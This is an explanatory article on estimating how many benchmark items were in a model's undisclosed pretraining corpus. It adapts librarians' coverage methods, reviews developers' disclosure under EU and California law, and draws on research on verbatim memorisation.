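# Estimating how much of a benchmark was in an undisclosed training corpus, with methods from library science

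## What is being estimated, and why it cannot be counted

A language model is a computer program that takes a passage of text and assigns a probability to each token, a word or word fragment, that might come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. In the first and largest stage of training, called pretraining, the model learns from a body of text called the pretraining corpus. Some developers now report training on more than ten trillion tokens.

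A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare models. Each question or task, with its answer if it has one, is a benchmark item. Researchers generally treat a high score as evidence that a model can handle problems of that kind, including new ones. The score is weaker evidence if the items were in the training data, because the model may be reproducing an answer from that data. Contamination is the usual name for the presence of benchmark items in training data.

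*Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had reached the state of the art on programming problems from the competition site Codeforces, and that contamination played no part. Outsiders later showed that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten problems published before 2021 and none of the more recent ones they tried. Ten problems is a small sample, and newer problems may be harder, but difficulty alone does not easily explain a drop from 100% to zero.

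Items reach training data by several routes. Benchmark creators often post their test sets on public sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where web crawlers collect them. Many items are also based on older public text. The reading-comprehension benchmark SQuAD takes its passages from Wikipedia, so even its withheld questions are about text that is probably in a model's training data. Researchers who test a model through its developer's servers also send the developer the items, which it may store and later train on.

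As Zhang and colleagues point out, the designer of an evaluation used to specify both the training set and the test set, and could keep them apart. Today developers choose their own training data, while other people write the tests and often publish them. When a developer keeps its training data private, as often happens, nobody outside the developer has both sets.

### Coverage, and the errors of a test

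Coverage is the share of a stated list of items that a collection contains. For a benchmark and a pretraining corpus it is a simple fraction:

coverage = *k* / *N*

*N* is the number of items in the benchmark, and *k* is the number of those items in the corpus. If a benchmark has 500 items and 120 of them were in the corpus, coverage is 24%. Anyone can find *N* by counting the published test set, but finding *k* requires access to the corpus. The fraction describes the benchmark, and a reader can learn almost nothing about the corpus from it. At 200 tokens each, those 120 items would make up about 2.4 billionths of a ten-trillion-token corpus.

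A developer could search its own corpus for the benchmark's items once it had decided what counts as a match. An outsider usually has only the model and has to rely on presence tests, which are procedures that use a model's behaviour to guess whether an item was in its training data. For example, an investigator might give the model the opening words of an item and see whether it completes the rest verbatim.

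Such guesses can be wrong in both directions, and two numbers describe how often. Sensitivity is the probability that the test flags an item that was in the corpus. The false-positive rate is the probability that it flags an item that was not. Suppose an email spam filter receives 1,000 messages, 100 of them spam, and moves 80 of the spam messages and 45 of the 900 genuine ones into the spam folder. Its sensitivity is 80/100, or 0.8, and its false-positive rate is 45/900, or 0.05. Estimating the share of spam from the 125 messages in the folder would give 12.5%, when the true figure is 10%.

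For a presence test, the figure corresponding to the 12.5% is the flagged share, which is the fraction of tested items that the test marks as present, before any correction. Of these quantities, an outsider observes only the flagged share directly, and cannot tell from it alone how good the test is.

### How much developers disclose

Estimation would be unnecessary if developers published their corpora or did the counting themselves, and some do. Zhang and colleagues examined the flagship models of 30 developers, using results released before September 2024, and found usable information for nine. Four developers had released the training data, so anyone could search it. Five others, including OpenAI for GPT-4 and Meta for Llama 3.1, had published overlap figures and described how they obtained them. Google had given too little detail about its method for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the other 20 developers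 had published no analysis. Zhang and colleagues checked only whether a developer had reported something meaningful, and did not assess whether its method was sound.

*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, October 2026) gives a more recent and more detailed picture. It audits 41 entries from 17 model families, where an entry is one release or a group of variants that share documentation. The audit covers only models whose weights (the numerical parameters that make up the trained model) anyone can download, which excludes closed commercial models such as GPT-6 and Claude. Islam and Zaman read the technical reports and other official documentation for each entry and checked them against 24 yes-or-no indicators of pretraining disclosure. These indicators come from the 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scoring scheme run from Stanford, and cover matters such as where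 the data came from, how the developer filtered it, how large it was and how much computing power the training took.

The mean score was 8.90 out of 24, but it combines two very different groups. The 14 entries whose developers also released training code and data, or enough information to reconstruct them, scored between 14 and 18. The 27 entries with downloadable weights and little else scored between 1 and 10. Disclosure is not improving with time either. Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of successive releases within the same family, and the score fell in 11, rose in six and stayed level in seven. DeepSeek's entries, for example, fell from 6 to 3.

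For its Llama 1 model, Meta named seven sources of training data and gave the share of each, from 67% for Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, down to 2% for the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. An investigator could look for a benchmark in those sources. Meta's descriptions of the data for two later models don't name any sources to search. For Llama 2 it described only a new mix of publicly available sources, and for Llama 3.1 it gave proportions for four broad categories: general knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, code, and multilingual text.

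Two of the 24 indicators bear directly on contamination, and none of the 41 entries met either. One requires the developer to name an independent party with direct access to the training data. The other requires it to report the overlap between training data and test data for every capability evaluation it publishes, so a developer can fail despite reporting some overlap. In its Llama 3.1 report, Meta described a search for matching runs of eight tokens and gave results for its main benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues counted this as sufficient, but Islam and Zaman did not, because some results were missing. The 14 more open entries also failed the overlap criterion, but they all met the criterion that the data be described well enough for others to reproduce it. An outsider can therefore, in principle, count *k* for those models. None of the other 27 entries met that criterion, so outsiders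 cannot count *k* for them.

### What disclosure laws require

Two laws now oblige developers to publish something about their training data, and their reach includes the closed models that the audit left out.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later; models already on the market have until August 2027. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the form of the summary. For text, the provider ticks one of three sizes: under a billion tokens, between a billion and ten trillion, or more. The provider must name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public datasets of the same kind that the provider used. It must also list the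 top 10% of the internet domains it scraped, ranked by amount of content, with a lighter rule for small companies. The Commission chose not to require the exact mix of sources or any details of specific works.

A benchmark has practically no chance of crossing the 3% threshold. Ten thousand items at 200 tokens each come to two million tokens. If a provider used ten trillion tokens of public datasets, the threshold would be 300 billion tokens, which is 150,000 times the size of the benchmark. The list of domains might show that a provider had scraped GitHub, but not which files it had kept. The European Commission also recommends that providers tell rightsholders and others with a legitimate interest, on request, whether they scraped a particular domain. This is the closest the European rules come to letting outsiders search a training corpus, but it is voluntary and covers only whole websites.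 The AI Office, the Commission body that enforces the rule, does not check whether specific content went into a model.

Providers disclose less than the template asks for. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the amount of text as "more than 10 trillion tokens" and names a single dataset, Common Crawl. Where the template calls for a list of domains, it describes types of site, such as technical repositories and government resources. It mentions no benchmark. This is typical, according to AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). AIAL, a research group in Dublin, found that no provider had identified the specific websites it crawls, and that most of those using Common Crawl omitted the version. Common Crawl publishes dated snapshots, so an outsider who knew the version could at least search it for benchmark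 items and list candidates, though the provider's own filtering might have removed them.

AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* reports that by early December 2026 the group had found 80 summaries and graded 64 of them, using the method in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and the graded models from Anthropic and Meta did no better. Pleias, a small French developer, received the highest marks. The group could find no summary for another 46 models that appeared to need one.

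California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires less. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), calls for a "high-level summary" of the datasets under twelve headings, including their sources or owners and the number of data points, for which a general range is enough. A developer that listed its sources in detail might name a benchmark. Even then, an outsider could not conclude that the benchmark was in the pretraining corpus. The law defines training to include testing and validating a system, so the summary would also cover a test set used only for testing.

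OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in a few paragraphs. It refers to "trillions of tokens" and names no dataset. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reported in January that Anthropic's first filing was similarly general. xAI is challenging the law, AB 2013, as a violation of its right to free speech. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). A victory for the state would not change much for measuring contamination, since AB 2013 does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

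### The index and the corpus

Librarians have long worked with collections that they can query but not inspect. To estimate a commercial index's coverage, they list documents they know exist, search for each one (a known-item search) and calculate the share they find. The parts of this procedure have counterparts in the study of benchmark contamination.

| Coverage study of an index | Coverage study of a training corpus |
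|---|---|
| The index, whose full contents the librarian cannot list | The pretraining corpus, which the developer keeps private |
| Target documents known to exist | Benchmark items |
| The search box | A presence test |
| Share of target documents found | Flagged share |

The third row is the weakest, because an index returns a stored record while a presence test yields a guess. How far the correspondence holds despite that is the question for everything that follows. No published study appears to have applied known-item sampling to training corpora under that name. The nearest work, dataset usage inference, estimates how much of a given dataset a developer used in training. Individual steps of the procedure therefore rest on published results, while the procedure as a whole is an adaptation. In order, an investigator would have to:

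1. define presence, that is, decide what it means for an item to be in the corpus;
2. choose the benchmark items to test;
3. run a presence test on each item and record the flagged share;
4. measure the test's sensitivity and false-positive rate on reference items, whose presence or absence is known independently;
5. correct the flagged share for those errors and, where two different tests are available, use their overlap to estimate how many items both missed;
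6. interpret the resulting estimate of coverage, including what it implies for the model's benchmark score.

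## How librarians measure the coverage of a closed index

A librarian who helps with a systematic review, a study that tries to gather all the research on a question, has to choose which databases to search. Cochrane, which sets standards for medical reviews, prescribes a core set for reviews of treatments. In other fields the guidance is often just a list of databases that might help. The librarian would like to know how much of the relevant literature each database holds, but most commercial databases restrict downloads, so outsiders can't go through the whole index.

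Brody, Brill and Butcher (2023), in *Methods for Evaluating Database Coverage*, describe a way round this that needs only ordinary library skills. They call it the reference list search method, and it has five steps:

1. Choose evidence sources on the topic, usually systematic reviews or bibliographies, for their relevance, thoroughness and quality.
2. Extract the references from those sources. Together they form the "reference standard", the list of documents to look for.
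3. Run a known-item search for each reference in each database, using the title, the author and a keyword, or some other combination.
4. For each database, divide the number of references found by the number on the list.
5. Compare the proportions across databases.

The fourth step calculates the same fraction, *k* / *N*, but a librarian can observe *k*. Most of the judgement is in the first step. In an earlier study of COVID-19 databases, Butcher and other colleagues accepted a systematic review only if its authors reported searching at least four databases, since a review based on one database would mostly have listed documents that database held. The review also had to include at least five studies from 2020 or, if it included fewer than five studies in total, only studies from that year.

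The method takes a lot of time, and it can fail for practical reasons. Brody and colleagues tried it on medical education, taking their references from reviews by Best Evidence in Medical Education. Partway through, the group's website moved behind a paywall. Journal publishers had not consistently posted the lists of included studies, so the librarians searched the Internet Archive for old copies. By the time they wrote about the trial, they had paused it without producing any coverage figures.

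They had more success with a shortcut, the journal method, in which the librarian lists the important journals in a field and checks each database's documentation to see which of them it indexes. Of 26 journals relevant to medical education, PubMed (the free database of biomedical literature) indexed all 26, Scopus (a large subscription database) indexed 24, and ERIC (an education database) indexed four. But some databases index only some of a journal's articles, so finding a journal in the documentation does not guarantee that the database includes a given article.

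### Why the search is for a known document

The number of results from a topic search depends on both what the database contains and how good the search is, so comparing those numbers across databases does not measure coverage alone.

*Searching for observational studies* used a topic search of PubMed and citation links in another database, the Science Citation Index, to find studies of depression and coronary heart disease. Together, the two methods found 50 eligible articles. PubMed contained 48 of them (96%), but the topic search found only 39 (78%). It missed the other nine because their PubMed records lacked the search terms for depression, for heart disease or for both. Counting only the articles found by the topic search would therefore have underestimated PubMed's coverage.

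Comparisons between databases have the same problem. *Three options for citation tracking* reports a search for "complementary medicine" together with "obesity". It returned nine results in Scopus and six in Web of Science, the two large subscription databases, and 596 in Google Scholar. The gap comes partly from what the three services hold and partly from how they search. Web of Science, for instance, did not automatically look for variants of a word, while the other two did.

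*Analyzing the Utility of Openalex to Identify Studies for Systematic Reviews* distinguishes content coverage from content capture. Content coverage is whether OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly work, contains a record, and content capture is whether a searcher can find that record with the features on its website. Capture can change while coverage stays the same. OpenAlex removed large numbers of abstracts at the request of Springer Nature in 2022 and of Elsevier in 2024. A topic search could then miss an article whose title does not mention its subject, although the record was still in the catalogue and a search for the exact title would find it.

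### What the result inherits from the list

A known-item search shows whether a database holds a particular document. When librarians search for every document on a list, the share they find applies to a wider literature only as far as the list resembles that literature. Brody and colleagues give the example of a list drawn from reviews that exclude conference abstracts, qualitative research and anything not in English. The coverage figure from such a list leaves out the same kinds of document, so a database's poor coverage of them does not lower the figure.

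A small calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that 20% of the documents in a field are highly cited, and that a database holds 95% of those and 50% of the rest. Its coverage of the field is

0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 50% = 59%

Now suppose a librarian compiles a list in which half of the documents are highly cited, because reviewers and bibliographers tend to know those works. The expected share found is

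0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 50% = 72.5%

The librarian has made no search errors, and a longer list compiled the same way would not bring the figure closer to 59%.

Some of the largest coverage studies rely on well-known work in this way. In *Google Scholar, Web of Science, and Scopus* (2018), Martín-Martín and colleagues began with 2,299 highly cited English-language documents published in 2006, drawn from 252 Google Scholar subject categories. They collected 2,448,055 citations to those documents and compared how many each of the three services had recorded. Google Scholar consistently had the most. In 2021 the group published a larger comparison, with about 3.1 million citations, that added Microsoft Academic, Dimensions and COCI, an open index of citations.

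These studies look for citing documents, which need not be famous themselves. To get onto the list, a document must cite a famous one, and at least one of the services must have recorded the citation. Citations that all the services missed are left out of the calculation, so every service's share comes out higher than it would against a complete list. The choice of starting documents also affects the result. In the 2018 results, the citations that only Google Scholar had recorded were 19% to 38% non-English and came from work with much less scientific impact, on average, than the citations that Web of Science or Scopus also had. Because the services differ most on obscure documents, a list that favours prominent ones will make them look more alike than they are.

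### Two studies by known-item search

William Walters, a librarian at Manhattan University in New York, carried out the broadest recent study using known-item searching. In *Comparing Conventional and Alternative Mechanisms of Discovering and Accessing the Scientific Literature* (2025), he searched 15 services for 875 documents from seven fields: chemistry, materials science, cardiology, public health, economics, education and psychology. The services were Scopus, Web of Science, five single-subject databases, the university's library search, Google Scholar, OpenAlex, Dimensions (a catalogue similar to OpenAlex), the academic social networks ResearchGate and Academia.edu, and the pirate sites Sci-Hub and Anna's Archive.

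Google Scholar, OpenAlex and the university's library search had records for the most targets. Google Scholar alone had a higher coverage rate than all of the university's databases combined. Scopus covered more than Web of Science but less than Google Scholar, OpenAlex, Dimensions, one of the social networks and one of the pirate sites. Many of the single-subject databases had large gaps within their own subjects. A librarian judging these services by their descriptions would have expected nearly the opposite order, since the specialised databases are meant to cover their fields and the pirate sites are not meant to be catalogues.

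*Alternative mechanisms of discovering and accessing the economics literature* (Walters, 2026) follows up on one of the seven fields and describes the procedure in detail. Walters randomly selected ten of the 35 papers that the *Journal of Economic Literature* published in 2023, listed the 1,495 works they cited, and drew 125 of those at random. The sample contained 84 journal articles, 25 working papers, 11 books, three book chapters and two news items. Walters again searched 15 services, five of them new to the comparison.

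Walters counted three meanings of "found" separately: the service had a bibliographic record of the work, gave access to the full text in some version, or gave access to the full text in its final published form. A service's rank could depend on the definition. ResearchGate, for example, was among the best for records but not among the four services that gave free full text for the most works. Walters also switched off any links to the university's own subscriptions, so that a service got credit only for what it provided itself.

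No single-subject database, including EconLit, had records for more than 62% of the 125 works. The American Economic Association produces EconLit and also publishes the *Journal of Economic Literature*, so the choice of journal should, if anything, have helped EconLit. Walters attributes the gap to how the services are compiled. Conventional databases generally index everything in a chosen set of journals and book series and nothing outside it, while search engines and web-based catalogues collect records from the whole web, including the drafts and working papers that economists post there.

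### How precise a figure from 125 documents is

The 62% comes from a sample, and another random draw of 125 works would have given a somewhat different number. The binomial distribution, which describes the number of successes in a series of independent yes-or-no trials, gives a sense of how different. Finding 77 works out of 125 is a share of 0.616, which rounds to 62%. The standard error, the typical distance between a sample's share and the true one, is

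√(0.616 × 0.384 / 125) = 0.0435

An approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 8.5 percentage points, on each side of the estimate, from 53% to 70%. If a librarian repeated the whole procedure many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true coverage.

This interval is probably too narrow for economics in general, because the 125 works come from the reference lists of ten papers and so are not independent draws from the whole literature. A paper on an obscure branch of economic history may cite a dozen works that a database lacks, all for the same reason. If the correlation in coverage between works cited by the same paper were 0.1, the standard error would be about one and a half times as large, and the interval would run from 49% to 74%. The same problem would arise with a benchmark whose items come in batches from a few websites.

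Because every database is checked against the same list, comparisons between them can be more precise than their separate intervals suggest. Suppose one database has 77 of the 125 works, and another has those 77 plus 13 more, for a total of 90, or 72%. The second interval runs from 64% to 80% and overlaps the first, so the difference could look like chance. But the databases differ on only 13 works, and the larger one has all 13. If each difference were equally likely to favor either database, a result this one-sided would occur about once in 4,000 tries. It therefore helps librarians to record which items each database holds as well as how many.

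### Counting hits instead of looking for documents

In *Google Scholar to Overshadow Them All?* (2018), Michael Gusenbauer estimated the sizes of 12 academic search services without using a list of documents. He sent each service queries designed to match as many records as possible, refined them until the number of hits stopped rising, and took the highest number as an indication of the service's size. He compared his results with official figures or earlier estimates where these existed. He estimated that Google Scholar had 389 million records and concluded that earlier work might have underestimated its size by more than half.

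Gusenbauer later adapted the method to measure how much 56 databases hold on each of 26 subjects, in a study that Brody and colleagues recommend to librarians. The adapted method relies on words typical of a subject. In Scopus, about 0.22% of the records in physics and astronomy have the word "boson" in the title. A title search for "boson" in Web of Science gave 12,329 hits. If the word is equally common in physics records there, Web of Science has about 5.5 million physics records. Gusenbauer used 14 such words for each subject so that the result would not depend on any single word.

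The samples in citation studies are weak because they are not random. Gusenbauer objects instead to their size, since even two or three million citations are few beside an index of hundreds of millions of records. But a random sample of 1,000 documents estimates coverage to within about three percentage points whether the literature contains a million documents or a billion. A count of hits does avoid the problem of non-random sampling, because it uses every record that the service can search.

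Using hit counts to measure coverage has two problems. First, a hit count cannot show whether a particular document is in the index, which a study of benchmark contamination needs to establish for each item. We can know that Google Scholar has 389 million records without knowing which documents they cover, much as we can know that a model trained on more than ten trillion tokens without knowing which texts they came from. Second, the method depends on the service reporting its hits correctly.

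### Google Scholar's size in 2014

Google has never published the number of documents in Google Scholar. In *Methods for estimating the size of Google Scholar*, Orduna-Malea, Ayllón and colleagues (2015) estimated it in three ways, and their results show how far to trust the counts a search service displays.

Their first estimate of Google Scholar's size used eight earlier studies that had searched for the same kinds of document in Google Scholar and Web of Science. The median ratio of Google Scholar results to Web of Science results was three to one. Web of Science had about 57 million records in May 2014, which gives an estimate of about 171 million for Google Scholar.

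For the second estimate, they left Google Scholar's search box empty, set the date filter to a single year, and wrote down the number of results displayed. They did this for every year from 1700 to 2013, and the counts added up to 99.8 million articles. The same procedure for American court opinions gave another 26.5 million, for a total of 126.3 million.

The third estimate used what they called an absurd query. They searched for a very common term, such as the digit 1, and excluded a website that did not exist. The exclusion removes nothing, so the query should match almost every record. The total was 174.5 million with no date filter, 180.3 million with a filter for the whole period, and 172.9 million when they ran the query year by year.

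Orduna-Malea and colleagues put the size at 170 to 175 million records. They guessed that up to 10% of these were errors, such as duplicates, and settled on 160 to 165 million, though taking off the full 10% would have left 153 to 158 million. They found it reassuring that the outside estimate and the absurd queries agreed, since the two methods are so different. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the outside estimate could easily have been another number. Nine earlier studies had compared the two services by the citing documents each had recorded, and their median ratio was 2.4. Multiplying by 2.4 gives 137 million, which is closer to the result of the empty queries.

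Before they went year by year, the researchers had tried the obvious shortcut of an empty query for the whole period at once. These are some of the counts that Google Scholar displayed for articles:

| Date filter | Results displayed |
|---|---|
| 1700 to 2013 | 596,000 |
| 1900 to 2013 | 541,000 |
| 1950 to 2013 | 617,000 |
| 2000 to 2013 | 693,000 |
| 2000 only | 2,410,000 |

The count for 1700 to 2013 was 97,000 lower than the count for 2000 to 2013, even though the longer period includes every article from the shorter one. The count for the year 2000 alone was more than three times as high as the count for any of the ranges that included it. We can tell that some of these figures are wrong without knowing Google Scholar's true size.

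The year-by-year counts had similar faults. In 122 of the 314 years, excluding patents raised the number of results, even though removing a category should never add any. For 1840, Google Scholar displayed nine results when the search included records found only in other documents' reference lists, and 39 when it excluded them. In another search, it estimated 132 results, but the sixth page, which should have shown results 101 to 120, was empty. When the researchers opened the fifteenth page, the estimate rose to 521.

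Google labels these numbers as approximate, but they have some use. The yearly article counts from the empty and absurd queries had a correlation of 0.93, so both kinds of query showed much the same pattern across years. But their totals differed by 70 million, and someone who had tried only one kind would not have discovered the difference. In 2014, Khabsa and Giles had avoided displayed totals by using capture-recapture, which estimates the size of a population from the overlap between two incomplete samples of it.

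Newer search tools give even less reason to trust a displayed total. *The Return of the Hit Count in academic AI search?* (Tay, 2026) describes a search on JSTOR, a digital library of journals and books, that showed 52 results "selected" from 10,526. Tay argues that the larger number is most likely the size of the candidate pool the software gathered before ranking, not a count of matching documents. Many such tools rank documents by how similar their meaning is to that of the query. Every document is similar to some degree, so there is no natural cutoff that would define a set of matches to count.

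### When known-item sampling works

A known-item search also relies on the index's own software, but much less, because the librarian only needs to see whether one record appears. The librarian can then open the record and check that it is the right one. The method works well if the lookup is reliable, each item has a stable identity, and the list was compiled independently of the index.

A reliable lookup finds a document if the database holds it and returns no match otherwise. Library databases come close to this, but misses are more common than false matches. The librarian can rule out most false matches by comparing the author, title and date, whereas a misspelt title or a wrong year can hide a record. If a database holds 80% of the documents on a list and the librarian finds 97% of those, the measured coverage will be 77.6%. This method therefore usually underestimates coverage slightly,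 and trying a second combination of search terms can reduce the shortfall.

The librarian also has to be able to search the whole index. Web of Science is sold in packages, and Walters could report on it only from 2008 onwards, the period the university's subscription covered. Gusenbauer found 79 million records in the main Web of Science collection when he searched from the University of Innsbruck and just under 71 million from the Technical University of Munich, so two librarians could search Web of Science for the same list and correctly report different coverage.

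Stable identity means that the librarian can tell whether a record and an item on the list are the same thing. This is difficult when a service assembles its records automatically. Delgado López-Cózar, Orduna-Malea and Martín-Martín (2018), in *Google Scholar as a data source for research assessment*, explain that when Google Scholar's software finds a reference to a document it does not have, it creates a bare entry marked as a citation. A search for the title then returns this entry, even though Google Scholar has never had the document. If a copy later appears on the web, the software merges the copy's entry with the bare one. If a document disappears from the web, it eventually disappears from Google Scholar too, so the same search can return different results a year apart.

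Google Scholar groups a preprint, the version that authors post before formal publication, with the later journal article. *A comparison of preprint search aggregators* reports that a search limited to preprint sites then omits the preprint, and that users cannot turn the grouping off. Whether Google Scholar covers the preprint therefore depends on whether the librarian counts the two versions as one work. Walters's three definitions of "found" are a good remedy because they settle such questions before the search starts.

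The list used to measure coverage must be independent of the index, and this condition is the easiest to break without noticing. In October 2026, *OpenAlex covers nearly every OJS journal* (Casey M, 2026) reported that OpenAlex had articles from 95% of 55,705 active journals that run on Open Journal Systems, a free publishing platform, up from 80% a month earlier. The denominator was a list kept by the platform's developer, and OpenAlex had used the same list to find the journals it lacked and create 10,141 new journal entries.

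The 95% accurately measures the share of journals on that list with articles in OpenAlex, but it is a poor estimate of coverage for small journals on other platforms, which did not benefit from the same effort. The old figure of 80% is a better estimate for those journals because it was measured before OpenAlex worked through the list. An AI developer that removes a well-known benchmark's items from its pretraining corpus creates the same dependence in the opposite direction. The removal lowers coverage of that benchmark, so an investigator can infer little from that coverage about benchmarks the developer did not try to remove.

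## Why a language model cannot be looked up like an index

When a librarian adds an article to a database, the database gains a record of it. A search for the title returns that record, and adding more articles does not change it. Pretraining creates no such record. For each passage in the corpus, the training software slightly adjusts the model's weights to make each token more probable given the tokens before it. The software adjusts the same weights for every passage, and when training ends, no part of them corresponds to a single document.

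Known-item sampling requires a reliable lookup, items with a stable identity, and a list compiled independently of the index. All three conditions hold less well for a language model, especially reliable lookup, because a model may fail to reproduce any of a text that was in its corpus.

### From a training text to a reproduced text

One pass over a passage usually changes the weights very little. If the passage comes up again, the adjustments add up, and the model gives its tokens higher probabilities than it gives the tokens of similar text from outside the corpus. Researchers call this memorisation. Reproducing the passage takes more, because the model has to produce every token in turn and the probabilities multiply. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, give the example of a 50-token continuation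 in which each token has a probability of 90%:

0.9^50 ≈ 0.005

The model would produce the whole continuation about once in 200 tries. At 99% per token, it would do so in 61% of tries.

A text can leave clear traces in a model without ever appearing in its output. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) compared *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in the training data of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, with a book the same author published after training ended. Passages making up 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* had a higher probability than anything in the newer book's own prose, but only 12.3% of the book would come out word for word within 100,000 tries. The least probable memorised passages had probabilities of around 10^-21. At a thousand tries a second, producing one of them would take longer than the age of the universe. An investigator who has the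 model's weights can calculate these probabilities directly, but one who can only send prompts and read the replies would miss most of the book.

Models also lack the capacity to memorise everything. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on random tokens, which contain no general patterns to learn. The models stored more as the amount of data grew, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) also found that capacity grows roughly in line with the number of parameters, but measured only about 0.8 bits per parameter in a different set-up.

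Even at the higher figure of 3.6 bits per parameter, a model can store only a tiny fraction of a modern corpus. Meta trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Its capacity would be 28.8 billion bits, or about 0.002 bits per training token. A 200-token benchmark item would get about 0.4 bits on average, less than is needed to record the answer to one yes-or-no question. This is a long extrapolation, since the largest model in the capacity experiment had about 20 million parameters, but even a hundredfold error would leave far too little room to store the item.

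In practice, models memorise a few texts thoroughly and most texts hardly at all. In the books study, Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50, repeating this along the whole length of the book. These are the shares of two books that three models would reproduce, in pieces, with a probability of at least 1%:

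| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Both books were in the training data of all three models. Someone who looked up *Harry Potter* in Pythia would wrongly conclude that it was missing.

### What memorisation depends on

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) established three of the main factors that affect whether a model reproduces its training text. They tested GPT-Neo, a family of models with a public training corpus, by giving each model the start of a passage from that corpus and checking whether it reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. A model ten times as large reproduced 19 percentage points more of the passages. Models were also more likely to reproduce passages that had more copies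 in the corpus, and passages with longer prompts. The largest model reproduced 33% after a prompt of 50 tokens and 65% after 450. The sample deliberately over-represented repeated text, so these percentages are much higher than they would be for the corpus as a whole.

Later work has confirmed the effect of prompt length. *Shared Path* (2025) found it in multilingual models, with a few exceptions. In the books study, the share of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* that Llama 3.1 70B would reproduce rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80% when the prompts grew from 50 to 800 tokens. Benchmark items are rarely long enough for such prompts. With a 200-token item, checking a 50-token continuation leaves at most 150 tokens for the prompt.

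Observational studies have trouble separating the effects of repetition and simplicity, because text that occurs often may also be easy to predict. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) solved this by experiment. The researchers chose book passages, biographies and test questions, and removed documents that already matched them from the training data. They then inserted each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, chosen at random, and trained models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens.

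More copies led to stronger memorisation, and the larger models needed fewer of them. The same number of copies had less effect in the larger corpus. The finished model had not memorised texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training, but it had memorised more when they appeared only in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the losses. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, they found that adjustments from other training data partly counteract those from a repeated text, which is why such texts need so many copies.

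A single copy of a test question in the corpus was enough to raise accuracy on three of the benchmarks for models trained on 100 billion tokens. But when Wei and colleagues inserted questions from WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, in one format and asked them in another, the models did worse on those questions than on ones that had never been in the corpus. An investigator may therefore miss an item just by formatting the question differently from the copy in the corpus, whereas a librarian can find a book by its title however the catalogue lays out the record.

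The best measurement for ordinary text comes from OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training corpus is public. Cooper and colleagues drew 5,000 passages at random from Wikipedia entries in that corpus, gave the model 50 tokens of each, and checked whether its most probable continuation matched the next 50 exactly. It did for 37 passages, or 0.74%. In the earlier example, 120 of a benchmark's 500 items were in the corpus. At the same rate, a lookup would find about one of those 120 on average, and would have a 41% chance of finding none. The rate could be higher for benchmark items, because many have more copies online than a typical Wikipedia passage, but an outsider doesn't know how many of those copies reached the corpus.

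This also affects the choice of list. A famous article is as easy to look up in an index as an obscure one, so prominence distorts only which documents get onto the list. A popular benchmark, however, has more copies on the web, so its items are both more likely to be in a corpus and easier to detect there. The number of copies seems to matter much more than fame. Wei and colleagues found almost no difference between passages from popular and unpopular books when the number of copies was equal.

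### When the right text comes from somewhere else

A model can also produce an item that was never in its corpus. GPT-2 correctly completed about 6% of the prompts Carlini and colleagues gave it, although OpenAI had trained it on a different dataset. A GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. GPT-2's correct completions were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases.

A language model can sometimes work out an answer that it hasn't seen in training. Morris and colleagues give the example of a training text that asks for 2^100 and supplies the 31-digit answer. The answer is long and looks distinctive, but a model that can multiply could produce it without having seen it. Many mathematics and programming benchmarks consist of questions whose answers a capable model should be able to derive, so on these benchmarks the error from mistaking derived answers for memorized ones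 will grow as models improve.

Other items contain text from a well-known source. In the books study, Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books, reproduced passages from Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The passages were famous quotations in the book, including verses from the King James Bible and part of Barack Obama's speech to the 2004 Democratic convention. SQuAD has the same weakness, since a model that completes one of its passages may have learned that passage from Wikipedia.

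An index has one record for a document, or a few that a librarian can compare. In a model, the effects of similar texts blend, and according to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), models can piece a passage together from partly overlapping near-copies. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a model, collected the 50-token passages it could complete, deleted every exact copy of them from the corpus and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted passages. When the researchers also deleted text that only partly matched, the share fell to about 1%.

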